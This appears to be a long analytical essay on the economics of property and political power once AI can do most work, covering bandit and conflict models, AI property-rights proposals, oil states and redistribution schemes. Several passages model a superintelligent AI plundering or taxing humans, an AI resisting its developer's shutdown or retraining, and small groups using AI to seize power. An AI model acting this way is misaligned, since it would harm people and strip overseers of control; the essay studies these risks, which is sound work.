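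### Why the strong often hold back

In models by the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas, nobody enforces ownership, and each side divides its resources between producing things and fighting over what both sides have produced.

In a simple version, two sides have 100 units of resources each, and each side's share of the output equals its share of the total fighting effort. Each side does best by spending 50 on fighting and 50 on production. Together they produce 100 and get 50 each, half of what they would have had if neither had fought. Now suppose one side has 200 units and the other still has 100. Each spends 75 on fighting, and they produce 150 and split it equally. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side gives up less by neglecting production, so it spends a larger share of its resources on fighting and gets half the output with only a third of the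 resources.

The paradox depends on a unit of fighting effort being about equally effective for both sides. Suppose each side again has 100 units, but one side's weapons are 100 times as effective. That side spends only 9 units on fighting, while the other spends 91. Together they produce 100 with what remains, and the stronger side takes 91 of it. An AI with better weapons and plans would probably be the stronger side, so people could not count on the paradox to protect them.

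Skaperdas showed in 1992 that two sides may choose not to arm at all, even if they meet only once. This happens when weapons are ineffective enough and both sides contribute enough to what they produce together. A side that moves effort into weapons then loses more from lower output than it gains from a larger share. The peace can be very unequal, and it breaks down if one side contributes almost nothing.

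Mancur Olson reached a similar conclusion by asking why people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily to the wandering bandits he drove away. A wandering bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and keeps rivals out will collect from the same villages next year, so he leaves people enough to make planting worthwhile.

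Suppose villagers would harvest 100 sacks if nobody taxed them, and one sack less for each percentage point of tax. A 90% tax would bring in 9 sacks and a 50% tax would bring in 25, the most possible, so a bandit who settled there and wanted as much as he could get would leave the villagers half their harvest. He would also spend one sack on a ditch if it added more than two to the harvest, since he would take half of the gain. Olson called this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest, and warned that it weakens when a ruler expects to lose power. Such a ruler gains more by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes he still expects to collect from it.

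### Thompson's four cases

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies Olson's reasoning to an AI that cares nothing for people and always wants more resources. It might aim to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson then removes people's protections from the scenario one at a time.

**Sanctions.** People are still strong enough to punish the AI through their government. Stealing the zinc would cost the AI less than buying it, unless the government took the zinc back and imposed a penalty. The government will do this only if the theft costs people more than enforcement does. If enforcement costs $2 million a case, the AI will pay when it wants $5 million of zinc and steal when it wants $1 million. Thompson compares this with the petty crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would cost too much. The AI might avoid punishment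 by splitting a $5 million theft into five small ones, unless the government prosecuted them together.

An AI too strong for any government might still have rivals of equal strength that control nearby territories. People could then move to a territory whose AI takes less, and bring their capacity to produce zinc with them. The local AI can take everything once and lose them, or "skim" a moderate amount every year. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects people only if they can carry away what the AI wants. Skilled miners can, but people who live on the income from land, power stations and data centres would have to leave those assets behind.

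**Monopoly.** One AI rules everywhere, or the rivals have agreed not to compete. The AI can steal everything at once, or tax people moderately every year so that they keep producing. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year once people have lost everything, and *T* the yearly tax. Let *δ* be its discount factor, meaning the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on next year compared with this year. Taxing for ever is worth

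T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

and stealing is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

**δ(S − s) ≥ S − T**

The right side is how much more the AI gets today by stealing than by taxing. The left side is larger when the AI is more patient and when stealing does more damage to its later income. If S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10, the condition is 90δ ≥ 70, so δ must be at least about 0.78.

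| Discount factor | Value of taxing for ever | Value of stealing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 110 |
| 0.78 (7/9) | 135 | 135 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 1,090 |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software with backups doesn't grow old. But its patience would also depend on how long it expected to stay in charge. An AI would be in the same position as Olson's insecure ruler if it saw a one-in-four chance each year of losing its place to a newer system. It should then give next year a weight of no more than 0.75, which is too low in this example.

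Thompson applies this to AI safety. Some researchers want to train AIs to care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power. He warns that a powerful AI with such preferences would plunder. He is right about an AI that can already take everything, but the researchers aim to keep AIs from gaining that much power.

A patient AI might even commit to a fixed tax or a maximum share, as some kings did, so that people would produce more. Thompson applies the same logic to slavery, and says that a patient AI would feed, treat and educate its slaves if that raised their output. His model therefore gives some reason to expect people to survive, but very little to expect them to keep what they own.

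In a single encounter, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. If people have a large stock of zinc, it steals it. So people produce only what they need to live on, and offer to make more if the AI pays first. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor for the delay before delivery is at least I/E, where *E* is what the trade is worth to it and *I* is what it gets by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere. With E = 50 and I = 40, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. Thompson adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

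Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose sanctions, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is impatient.

### When people have nothing to withhold

The monopoly case works only because stealing reduces the AI's later income, so that *s* is below *S*. Thompson expects this because people who have lost everything have less reason to work, and because the seizure might permanently destroy workers and equipment. He also argues that the AI would want people to keep making zinc even if it could make zinc better itself, because its computing power would be worth more on harder problems.

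This suits a mine with human miners but not a robot-run power station, which would produce as much electricity the day after a seizure as the day before. If the AI can collect all of the output every year, *s* equals *S*. The left side of the condition is then zero and the right side is still 70, so taxing isn't worthwhile however patient the AI is.

The condition fails much earlier than that. With S = 100 and T = 30, the required discount factor rises quickly as seized assets become easier to run without their owners.

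| Later income after stealing (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | No discount factor below 1 is enough |

An AI that seizes assets therefore needs only to get as much from them each year as it would have collected in tax. In the example, it could destroy two thirds of what it seized and still end up better off than if it had taxed the owners.

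The other protections fail for the same reason. People who flee cannot take a solar farm with them, and a strike by people who do no work would have no effect. Thompson briefly answers that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people could pay it to limit any damage its projects did to them. But an AI that needs no human workers may still want land, electricity and chips, which everything else in an automated economy would also need. People could pay it only with things it wanted and had not already taken.

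Once machines can do nearly all the work, sanctions are the only one of Thompson's protections left. Owners could threaten to destroy what they couldn't defend, and an AI might leave them alone if the threat were believable. But guarding a few hundred data centres against their former owners doesn't look hard for a superintelligence.

### Letting AIs own property

Two proposals try to give AIs their own reason to protect ownership. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. The developer can switch it off or retrain it whenever its goals look wrong. A capable AI with its own goals would have reason to resist, the developer would have reason to act first, and each would know this about the other.

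In one model of the conflict, each side gets 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had kept the peace. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it.

Courts can enforce small bargains, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the basic rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, either side gains more from 1,667 trades than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, or keep their affairs private, since any of these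 could make AIs suddenly much stronger than people or hide how strong they were.

Their total leaves out discounting. With enough discounting, no number of trades would be sufficient, though they say it would only mean that more trades were needed. The discounted value of endless trades is 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ, the weight on each next trade, is above 0.9994. Frequent trade makes this condition easier to meet. At ten trades a day, an AI would still prefer trading even if it valued next year only about an eighth as much as this one.

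They also argue that fighting destroys some of the resources at stake. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40%, and both would prefer a settlement that gave them more. But if the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, which would leave people with between 4% and 24%. A peaceful settlement could therefore void most human property titles.

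Salib and Goldstein admit that their argument fails if human labour becomes worthless to AIs, or if an AI becomes strong enough to win a conflict while losing almost nothing. They think labour could keep its value for a long time, depending on what the AIs are short of. An AI short of chips might pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live. An AI short of energy would do better to let people starve, because they use energy too. Electricity looks like the tighter limit for the next few years, which makes the second case more likely, though they suggest that a very capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors.

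Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that even if AIs wanted no human work, people could live entirely on income from land and shares. AIs would leave their property alone because seizing it would make every other owner nervous. Assadi's example is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing.

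He also cites War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt to nationalise nearly everything between 1918 and 1921. He told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% (Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). Russia was also fighting a civil war, so seizure can't explain all of this. The losses it does explain came largely from peasants and workers who stopped producing what the state would take. Robots would not stop producing, but the example is still relevant to AIs that decide for themselves whether to invest, which are the ones Assadi has in mind.

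Salib and Goldstein take the AIs' goals as given, while Assadi claims that property rights would push companies to improve them. He argues that if AIs could keep their wages, a developer would get its money back only if it had trained them to want to pay. Filan replied that a developer able to do that could train its AIs to do anything else it wanted, so people wouldn't need property rights for protection. Assadi answered that the first AIs may be easy to train while their successors drift away from human wishes, and that the legal system should be ready for those successors. Assadi has a commercial interest in AI progress, as he is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

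Both proposals could also lead to Growiec and colleagues' scenario, in which people keep legal title to their property but own a shrinking share of the economy. AIs that earned and saved wages would replace founders as the owners of a growing share, and they could save more easily than people because they would not need to buy food.

### Would AIs protect only one another's claims?

AIs could value property rights highly and still not extend them to people. According to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, humans did not respect the property rights of dodos or of people from other cultures.

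American slavery is a more troubling precedent than the dodo. For two centuries, American courts enforced white people's contracts and kept their property fairly secure, while treating enslaved people as property. White owners didn't conclude that they would be enslaved next, because the two groups were easy to tell apart and the law kept them separate. Humans and AIs would be at least as easy to tell apart.

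Filan raised a similar objection with Assadi. If people did nothing useful, AIs could agree to stop respecting only the property of useless owners and keep trading among themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs would expect to become useless too, when newer models replaced them, and a rule against idle owners would then threaten their savings. The strongest AIs might have nothing to fear, but the weaker ones could stop working or demand higher pay. Filan objected that the strongest could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thought that small models might always be cheaper for simple jobs, and that threatened AIs could wreck their own data centres first.

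This argument works only if AIs care what happens to their savings after they stop being useful. Under Thompson's condition, an AI that cared only about its working life would have more reason to steal if it expected to be replaced soon, because it would be less patient.

Assadi also points to the large gaps in ability that already exist. Amazon uses contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, but it doesn't take his cart. The comparison leaves out the government, which would stop Amazon if it tried. Assadi's argument is meant for a world where nobody could stop the strongest party, so the ice cream seller's safety is weak evidence for it.

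His own historical examples are less comforting than he suggests. He considers Tasmania the clearest case in which taking everything benefited the conquerors, because the British arrived suddenly and found no authority to negotiate with. Elsewhere, he says, conquerors usually took less than everything, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But even the gentler policy he credits to Thomas Jefferson aimed to get most of the Native Americans' land, by teaching them farming methods that needed less of it. A family that lost most of its property in the same way would not feel that the new rulers had respected ownership.

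The argument works best for a slow transition in which many kinds of AI work in the same firms as people and own shares in the same companies, because no clean line would then divide owners who are safe from owners who aren't. Assadi accepts that a single AI far ahead of the rest would have no reason to respect anyone's property, since no one else's trust would matter to it. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly without needing more chips, at 5% to 10%. Someone who thinks it much more likely should have much less confidence in his proposal.

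### Policing claims in space

Distance would make enforcement harder still. If someone seized a settled galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to let another respond. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, addresses this problem in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which develops an idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent guard that would always be stronger than anyone in the colony the probe founded.

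The guard would stop the colony from taking resources that belonged to others. It would also prevent anyone from creating suffering on an astronomical scale or triggering a disaster that could destroy the universe, if physics allows one. No new probe could leave without a copy of the guard. Colonists could ask it to enforce contracts with people in other star systems, but would otherwise govern themselves.

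Forethought thinks settled stars might be easy to defend even without a guard. The better argument for a guard concerns stars that nobody has reached yet. If settlers could own whatever they reached first, they might burn much of the available energy trying to arrive sooner. A guard could stop this race by enforcing a speed limit.

A guard would protect whatever division of the stars its makers had agreed on, so somebody would have to settle the division before the probes left. A bad rule would be very hard to change afterwards. A fault shared by every copy could put all the colonies at risk at once. The guard would probably also have to watch every large factory. Forethought suggests letting the guards switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. It would probably oppose using guards at all if engineers couldn't guarantee that they would enforce only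 a narrow code.

People would need that guarantee on Earth long before any probe reached another star. If a government could build an incorruptible guard for a distant colony, it could use one to protect its own land register. Otherwise, its citizens' property would depend on whether the most powerful AI chose to respect it.

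## Political power when labour is no longer needed

Rulers have usually needed other people to grow food, pay taxes and fight, and those people have sometimes refused. A government or a few owners with enough machines could manage without them. This matters for property because whoever holds political power makes the laws about ownership, and concentrated ownership could change who holds that power.

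### Democracy as a concession

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a concession by rich elites to people who might otherwise revolt. An elite that faces unrest can offer people money, repress them or give them the vote. Giving them the vote means giving up power for good, so the theory has to explain why an elite would do it.

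Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures, gives the condition for revolt. Let θ be the share of income that goes to the rich, and μ the share of the economy's productive capacity that a revolt would destroy for good. If total income is 1, everyone else now has 1 − θ between them. After a revolt they would share whatever was left, which is 1 − μ. Revolt pays when 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, or

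**θ > μ**

Suppose total income is 100 and the richest tenth receive 60 of it, leaving 40 for everyone else. A revolt that destroyed half the economy would leave everyone else with 50, so they would gain from it. If it destroyed 70%, they would have only 30, so they would accept the existing distribution.

The elite could try to buy people off, but once the crowds go home, it has no reason to keep paying. Suppose a revolt is possible only one year in ten, and people give next year nine tenths of the weight they give this year. If the elite paid only in years when a revolt was possible, even generous transfers would make everyone else's income worth about 43 a year, less than the 50 they could get by revolting. If they had the vote, they could tax the rich every year and would have about 54, so the vote would prevent this revolt. This assumes that a tax at rate τ wastes τ²/2 of total income,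 which makes 56% the rate that most voters prefer.

Democracy would cost the rich 29 of their 60 every year, while repression would cost them money only in years of unrest. In this example, they would therefore grant the vote only if they couldn't rely on repression to work. Greater inequality makes people more willing to revolt, but it also makes the rich more willing to repress them, because voters would tax the rich more heavily. In Acemoglu's model, democracy therefore arises only at moderate levels of inequality.

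Acemoglu mentions two rival explanations for why elites widened the franchise. In one, they wanted to reduce political patronage, which was costing them money. In the other, they profited from a better-educated workforce. He says some evidence supports the link between unrest and democracy, but much work remains to be done. The education theory is no more reassuring than his own, since owners of robots would have no workers to educate. The patronage theory is more hopeful, because elites could still want cleaner government when nobody works.

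### How AI could change both numbers

AI would raise θ by moving income from wages to capital. In the earlier example, full automation raised the richest tenth's share of income from 47% to 88%.

The condition θ > μ assumes that revolts always succeed. If a revolt succeeds with probability *p* and failed rebels end up with nothing, revolting is worthwhile when *p*(1 − μ) > 1 − θ. The table shows how high *p* must be if a successful revolt destroys 30% of the economy.

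| Capital's share of income | Richest tenth's share of income | Chance of success that makes revolt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47% | About three in four |
| 70% | 71% | About two in five |
| 100% | 88% | About one in six |

With full automation and no redistribution, people would have so little to lose that revolt would be worth trying even if it were unlikely to succeed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, argue that revolt is more likely in recessions, when people give up less by revolting. People without jobs would always be in that position.

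Automated weapons would have the opposite effect, because they would lower a revolt's chance of success, and an army that fought without restraint could destroy more of what the rebels hoped to win. In the simple condition, an army that always wins is equivalent to μ = 1. Since θ can't exceed 1, no amount of inequality would then make revolt worthwhile.

AI could also lower μ, because a robot-run power station would keep working for whoever captured it. Revolt would therefore be most tempting if capital earned most of the income while human soldiers and police still guarded that capital. If weapons were automated first, people might never get that chance.

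### Redistribution or repression

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models automation and revolt together. Each worker has only a rough idea of how strong the government is, and joins a revolt if enough others seem likely to. In the model, the government's chance of surviving is proportional to workers' income divided by capital's income. If the split goes from 60:40 to 40:60, that ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.67, and the government's chance of surviving falls by more than half.

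Each firm ignores its own small effect on the risk that people will seize the capital, so firms automate more than owners as a group would like. If a government acted only for the owners and could only limit automation, it would choose the level of automation that maximised workers' pay. But governments can also redistribute or repress. Redistribution becomes more expensive as automation spreads, because people have more to gain from seizing capital. Repression costs a fixed share of output, because a government needs an army and police no matter how many jobs machines have taken.

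As the economy approaches full automation, the owners in the model would give up half of all income in taxes to fund public services. They could keep at most 50%, and some risk of revolt might remain. If repression cost a fifth of output and failed one time in twenty, the owners could expect to keep 76% (0.95 × 80%), so they would choose repression. By the same calculation, owners in a democracy would support a coup once taxes rose above 24%. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the economy ends in repression unless the threat of revolt is weak or repression is very expensive. They add that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper.

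Governments have used both repression and compensation in such conflicts. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared for their jobs, while American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers.

The result depends heavily on what makes people revolt. In the model, people compare their lives with what they could seize, so growth never makes them less likely to revolt. If they cared mainly about their own standard of living, the share of the economy needed for redistribution would fall as the economy grew. By Scott Alexander's arithmetic, 1% would be enough after a hundredfold expansion, and few rulers would choose a police state to save 1%. People probably care about both their standard of living and what they could seize. The model also leaves out rulers' fear of losing power, which might matter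 more to them than the expense.

### The pessimists' case

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the "resource curse" hypothesis that states rich in natural resources tend to have worse democracy, development and civil liberties. The related "intelligence curse" hypothesis is that automation could have a similar effect on advanced economies.

The argument for an intelligence curse begins with why states have treated people better since the Industrial Revolution. Moral ideas changed and countries grew richer, but states also had a selfish reason. To be strong, a country needed educated workers, customers with money and scientists with enough freedom to do good work. A state that lives on oil needs these much less. If machines did all the work, every state could do without them, and states that spent less on people and more on machines might outcompete the rest. Strikes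 would have no effect, and governments would have no economic reason to invest in schools.

Labour has also given people without money some influence, because rich investors have to persuade gifted people to work for them. An investor who could run a thousand copies of the best AI researcher wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies similar reasoning to government, and its argument doesn't depend on a coup or a sudden AI takeover. In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, a writer who worked on the paper lists what keeps states dependent on people: human officials do the state's thinking, humans staff its army and police, citizens can revolt, and voters can remove leaders. The writer expects AI to weaken all of these at about the same time as it reduces labour's share of income.

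*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. This complaint is reasonable, because millions of newly unemployed voters might elect a government that stopped companies from building data centres long before officials and soldiers became unnecessary.

A faster transition would leave less time for such a reaction, because elections and court cases would still run on their old timetables. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. They calculate that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast.

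MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that whoever controls the most capable AI could seize power. Today's dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, leak plans or change sides. Machines built to be loyal would do none of these things. MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to agree on how to share power before AI reaches that point, because anyone with an overwhelming lead would have no need to agree. They also suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies.

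### Two replies to the pessimists

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people who are old, disabled or destitute, although employers place little value on their labour. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop such payments from continuing forever. If one rich person evades taxes, everyone else's taxes fund the courts that force that person to pay, and everyone knows that the same would happen to them.

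Pensions are weaker evidence than they seem that people without jobs would keep receiving payments, because old people vote, most of them worked for decades, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. Foreign aid is a harder test because its recipients have no vote in the donor countries, and rich governments spend well under 1% of national income on it. This suggests that transfers depend more on the vote than on generosity. People without jobs could probably keep their payments as long as elections remained meaningful.

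Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to think income from inherited wealth is less deserved than wages.

They respond to the fear that democracy would end by arguing that political power may come from the ability to destroy things as well as the ability to produce them. AI might let far more people cause enormous damage, for example by engineering a virus. Blackmailing the rich with a virus is illegal, but they regard the law as a political choice, and think people could design a safer system that gave everyone enough power to demand a say. They compare this to how people started going to the gym when physical work disappeared, rather than returning to the fields to stay fit.

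The comment by a contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* raises two objections. First, a virus kills people but doesn't damage data centres, so the more a state runs on machines, the less a virus threatens it. Second, if ordinary people could cause disasters, rulers would have a strong reason to watch them closely or reduce their numbers. Both objections seem right about viruses, but a threat aimed at the machines would avoid only the first.

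Trammell and Ho describe such a threat, in which the government would give each citizen some valuable equipment with a "kill switch" that let its owner shut it down or destroy it. People could then switch off capital much as strikers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be very dangerous. They use it mainly to show how far control over capital could go. As with strikes, one person acting alone would hardly matter, so people would have to organise. Unlike strikers, they would also depend on whoever maintained the equipment not to disable the switches.

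### Free land and serfdom

In a 1970 theory of how labour scarcity affects people's freedom, the economist Evsey Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who live without working cannot all exist together, although any two of them can.

Suppose a peasant can grow 20 sacks of grain on unclaimed land and would grow 20 on a lord's estate. The lord has to pay the full 20 to keep the peasant and earns nothing. If the law forbids the peasant to leave and a person can survive on 8 sacks, the lord can take 12. Now suppose the population grows until all the land has owners and one more worker adds only 8 sacks. The lord can then pay 8 and live on rent without forcing anyone to stay.

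Domar's main example was Russia, which conquered large areas of thinly settled land in the sixteenth century. Peasants moved there, the landowners who served in the army lost their workers, and the state gradually took away the peasants' right to leave. A law code of 1649 completed the process.

On Domar's reasoning, the danger in an automated economy is neglect rather than serfdom. Such an economy would resemble the full country, where labour is plentiful, more than the empty one, where it is scarce. Owners would have no reason to enslave people whose work added nothing, but they would also have no reason to hire them or bargain with them.

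But the value of labour alone doesn't determine how workers are treated. The Black Death made workers scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century, and English landowners tried to hold down wages by law, yet serfdom in England faded. Domar acknowledged that his theory couldn't explain this without politics. Since scarce labour doesn't always lead to serfdom, people may not always be neglected when their labour is no longer needed.

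### Oil income and democracy

Oil states are the closest existing case of governments that can fund themselves without taxing most people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money let their governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces. In a 2012 book he wrote that oil states were 50% more likely than others to be ruled by autocrats.

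Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries. For example, weak institutions might lead to dictatorship and also keep other industries from developing, leaving a country dependent on oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that growing oil income did not generally make a country less democratic.

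Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears in the same data from about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the profit themselves. The reply is plausible because oil income can't strengthen a ruler who doesn't receive it, but the evidence covers a shorter period in which many other things changed. If the reply is right, the effect of AI income on democracy would also depend on who received it.

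Norway shows that oil income doesn't have to end democracy. It had an elected parliament, independent courts and votes for all adults long before companies found oil there in 1969. Its government taxes oil profits heavily and saves much of the money in a public fund. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax on their wages, so Norway can't show what would happen if its government no longer needed their work or taxes.

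Kuwait's history fits the pessimists' view better. Before oil, its ruling family depended on taxes from merchants, who could move to another port if the ruler asked for too much. In 1938 the merchants pressed the ruler into accepting an elected council, which he dissolved within months. Oil exports began in 1946, and the rulers no longer needed the merchants' money. The political scientist Jill Crystal argues that the merchants gave up their claim to power in return for a share of the oil wealth. Kuwait did create an elected parliament in the 1960s, which has been the most assertive in the Gulf, but the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years.

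Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have nonetheless received free health care, cheap housing and government jobs for decades. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on its citizens and sent troops to help put down an uprising in neighbouring Bahrain. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a choice between redistribution and repression, but the Saudi rulers could afford both and gave up no power.

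In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, roughly nine out of ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and receive few of the benefits. Citizens are treated better although the economy hardly needs their labour, so citizenship matters more there than usefulness. This supports Trammell and Ho on transfers but not on democracy, because the citizens who receive the money can't vote their rulers out.

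### Who holds the decisive assets

Political power in an automated economy would depend on who holds the chips, energy supplies and automated weapons. The holders could be private owners, the state or a small group in command of the most capable AI.

| Holder | Courts | Voters | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners | Owners need them to settle disputes with one another | Can tax owners, who will spend heavily to influence them | Other owners, while there are many |
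| The state | Hard to enforce a ruling against the government | Control nearly everything if elections stay fair | Mostly foreign states |
| A small group commanding AI | Can issue rulings that the group ignores | Can vote but cannot remove the group | Only those with comparable AI |

**Private owners.** Many competing owners would want reliable courts, because each would fear being cheated by the others. They would also have reasons to resist voters. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) compares one person, one vote with one dollar, one vote. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, democratic voting leads to less automation than a competitive market would, while voting by wealth may lead to too much. The gap between the two outcomes widens as wealth becomes more concentrated, which gives owners and voters more to fight over.

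Owners can control policy without abolishing elections. In another model in Acemoglu's lectures, an elite that loses formal power to voters spends more on informal power, such as lobbying, until it gets its way as often as before. Smaller elites do better because each member keeps a larger share of the gain and has less reason to rely on others to spend. A few AI companies would find this easier than thousands of factory owners did. Acemoglu also shows that the result fails when elites face limits on what they can do in a democracy, which is a good argument for strict rules on political spending while voters can still pass them.

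The state could own capital without planning the economy centrally. Trammell and Patel imagine AI entrepreneurs competing with one another while the state owns all the capital and sends people cash. Citizens would decide what to consume and how to vote, and no private owner would be rich enough to buy an election.

The drawback of state ownership is that whoever won an election would control everyone's income, including that of judges, journalists and the opposition. A government facing defeat would have much more to lose than governments do now. Ross's evidence fits this case best, and Norway's experience suggests that strong courts and parliaments can contain the danger if they are in place before the money arrives. State ownership would also make a country easier to take over, because a faction that captured the government would control the whole economy too.

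*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use advanced AI internally, argues that a small group within a government or an AI company could use highly capable systems to organise a coup without the many helpers that coups have usually needed, and leave less of a paper trail.

*Misalignment or misuse* (2025) describes a dilemma in which AI that pursues its own goals might overpower everyone, while AI that reliably obeys gives enormous power to whoever commands it. It concludes that probably no human can be trusted with so much power. Developers could reduce the danger of misuse by training AI to refuse orders to seize power, and by requiring several people with different interests to approve any important change to it. Both measures have to apply to the developers too.

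Courts and voters could do little once a group had used AI to take control, so the best protection is rivals who can act early. Other companies and governments with comparable AI could detect a coup or resist it, but they might also start a war or rush their own AI development carelessly to avoid being dominated. Members of the group could also turn on one another, since one of them could later gain sole control of the AI.

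Private owners might one day pay for a coup, and a state that owned everything could fall to whoever commanded its machines. Returning to shared power would be much harder. An elite that can't rely on its soldiers has a reason to share power, but a group with an unbeatable automated army would have no revolt to fear (a μ of 1), so it would give up power only by choice.

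## Public funds, shares for citizens and taxes on capital

Voters who want a share of an automated economy would do best to claim it while elections still matter and employers still need workers. Economists, AI companies and politicians have suggested several ways to do this, which differ in how much they would pay citizens and how much control they would give them over the machines that generate the income.

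### How much control citizens get

Trammell and Ho ranked the main proposals by how much control of capital they give citizens. Philanthropy gives the least, because owners hand out money by custom and nobody else has a claim to it. Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes relying on it. The other four schemes give progressively more.

| Scheme | Who owns the capital | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
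| Universal basic income (regular cash for everyone) | Private owners | Elect politicians who tax and regulate firms in the country |
| Sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) | The state | Elect politicians who also control the fund's shares |
| Universal basic capital (income-earning assets for everyone) | Each citizen | Vote their own shares and collect the dividends |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen | Also shut down their own equipment |

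The difference between taxing a company and owning part of it matters most when the company moves abroad. A country that funds its basic income by taxing an AI company's profits would lose that revenue if the company left. A public fund that owned a tenth of the company would still collect a tenth of its dividends, as long as courts in the new host country recognized the fund's shares.

The order isn't strict. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give people more say than millions of tiny private holdings would. Citizens' shares might also carry no votes.

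Trammell and Ho compare the choice between giving people cash and giving them capital to the choice between cash and food stamps. People with a basic income could buy shares themselves, so a government needs a reason to buy shares for them. They offer three. People might save too little, because they are used to living on wages. Large investors get better returns, so one big fund could do better than many small savers. And widespread ownership protects everyone, including people who would rather have had the cash, from a few very rich owners. The last reason is the most persuasive, since better advice or cheap index funds could deal with most of the other two.

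Most proposals to give citizens shares would stop people from selling them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people sold theirs for very little, and within a few years managers and a small group of financiers controlled much of the economy. A ban on sales prevents this, but it also stops a family from selling its shares to pay for an emergency.

### What each tool does at each stage

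Growiec and colleagues examine three stages: AI as a tool, AI that does some essential tasks alone, and AI that does all of them. In the first two, human work stays scarce, so inequality eventually falls back towards its old level even if governments do nothing. Inequality stays high permanently only under full automation.

They find that a basic income does little by itself to reduce inequality. If one person has $10,000 and another has $90,000, giving each of them $12,000 leaves the gap at $80,000. Who pays for it matters more. The amount also has to grow with the economy. A payment of $12,000 is about 13% of American output per person today, but would be 0.13% after a hundredfold expansion. Shares avoid this problem because their income grows with the capital.

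| Policy | While some work still needs people | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Spreads ownership and income | Spreads both, and largely determines who gets what |
| Tax on capital, chips or robots, paid out as basic income | Spreads income but not ownership | Same |
| Permits to build chips and robots, with the proceeds paid out | Spreads income but not ownership | Same |
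| Tax on land or energy, paid out | Spreads income somewhat | Same |
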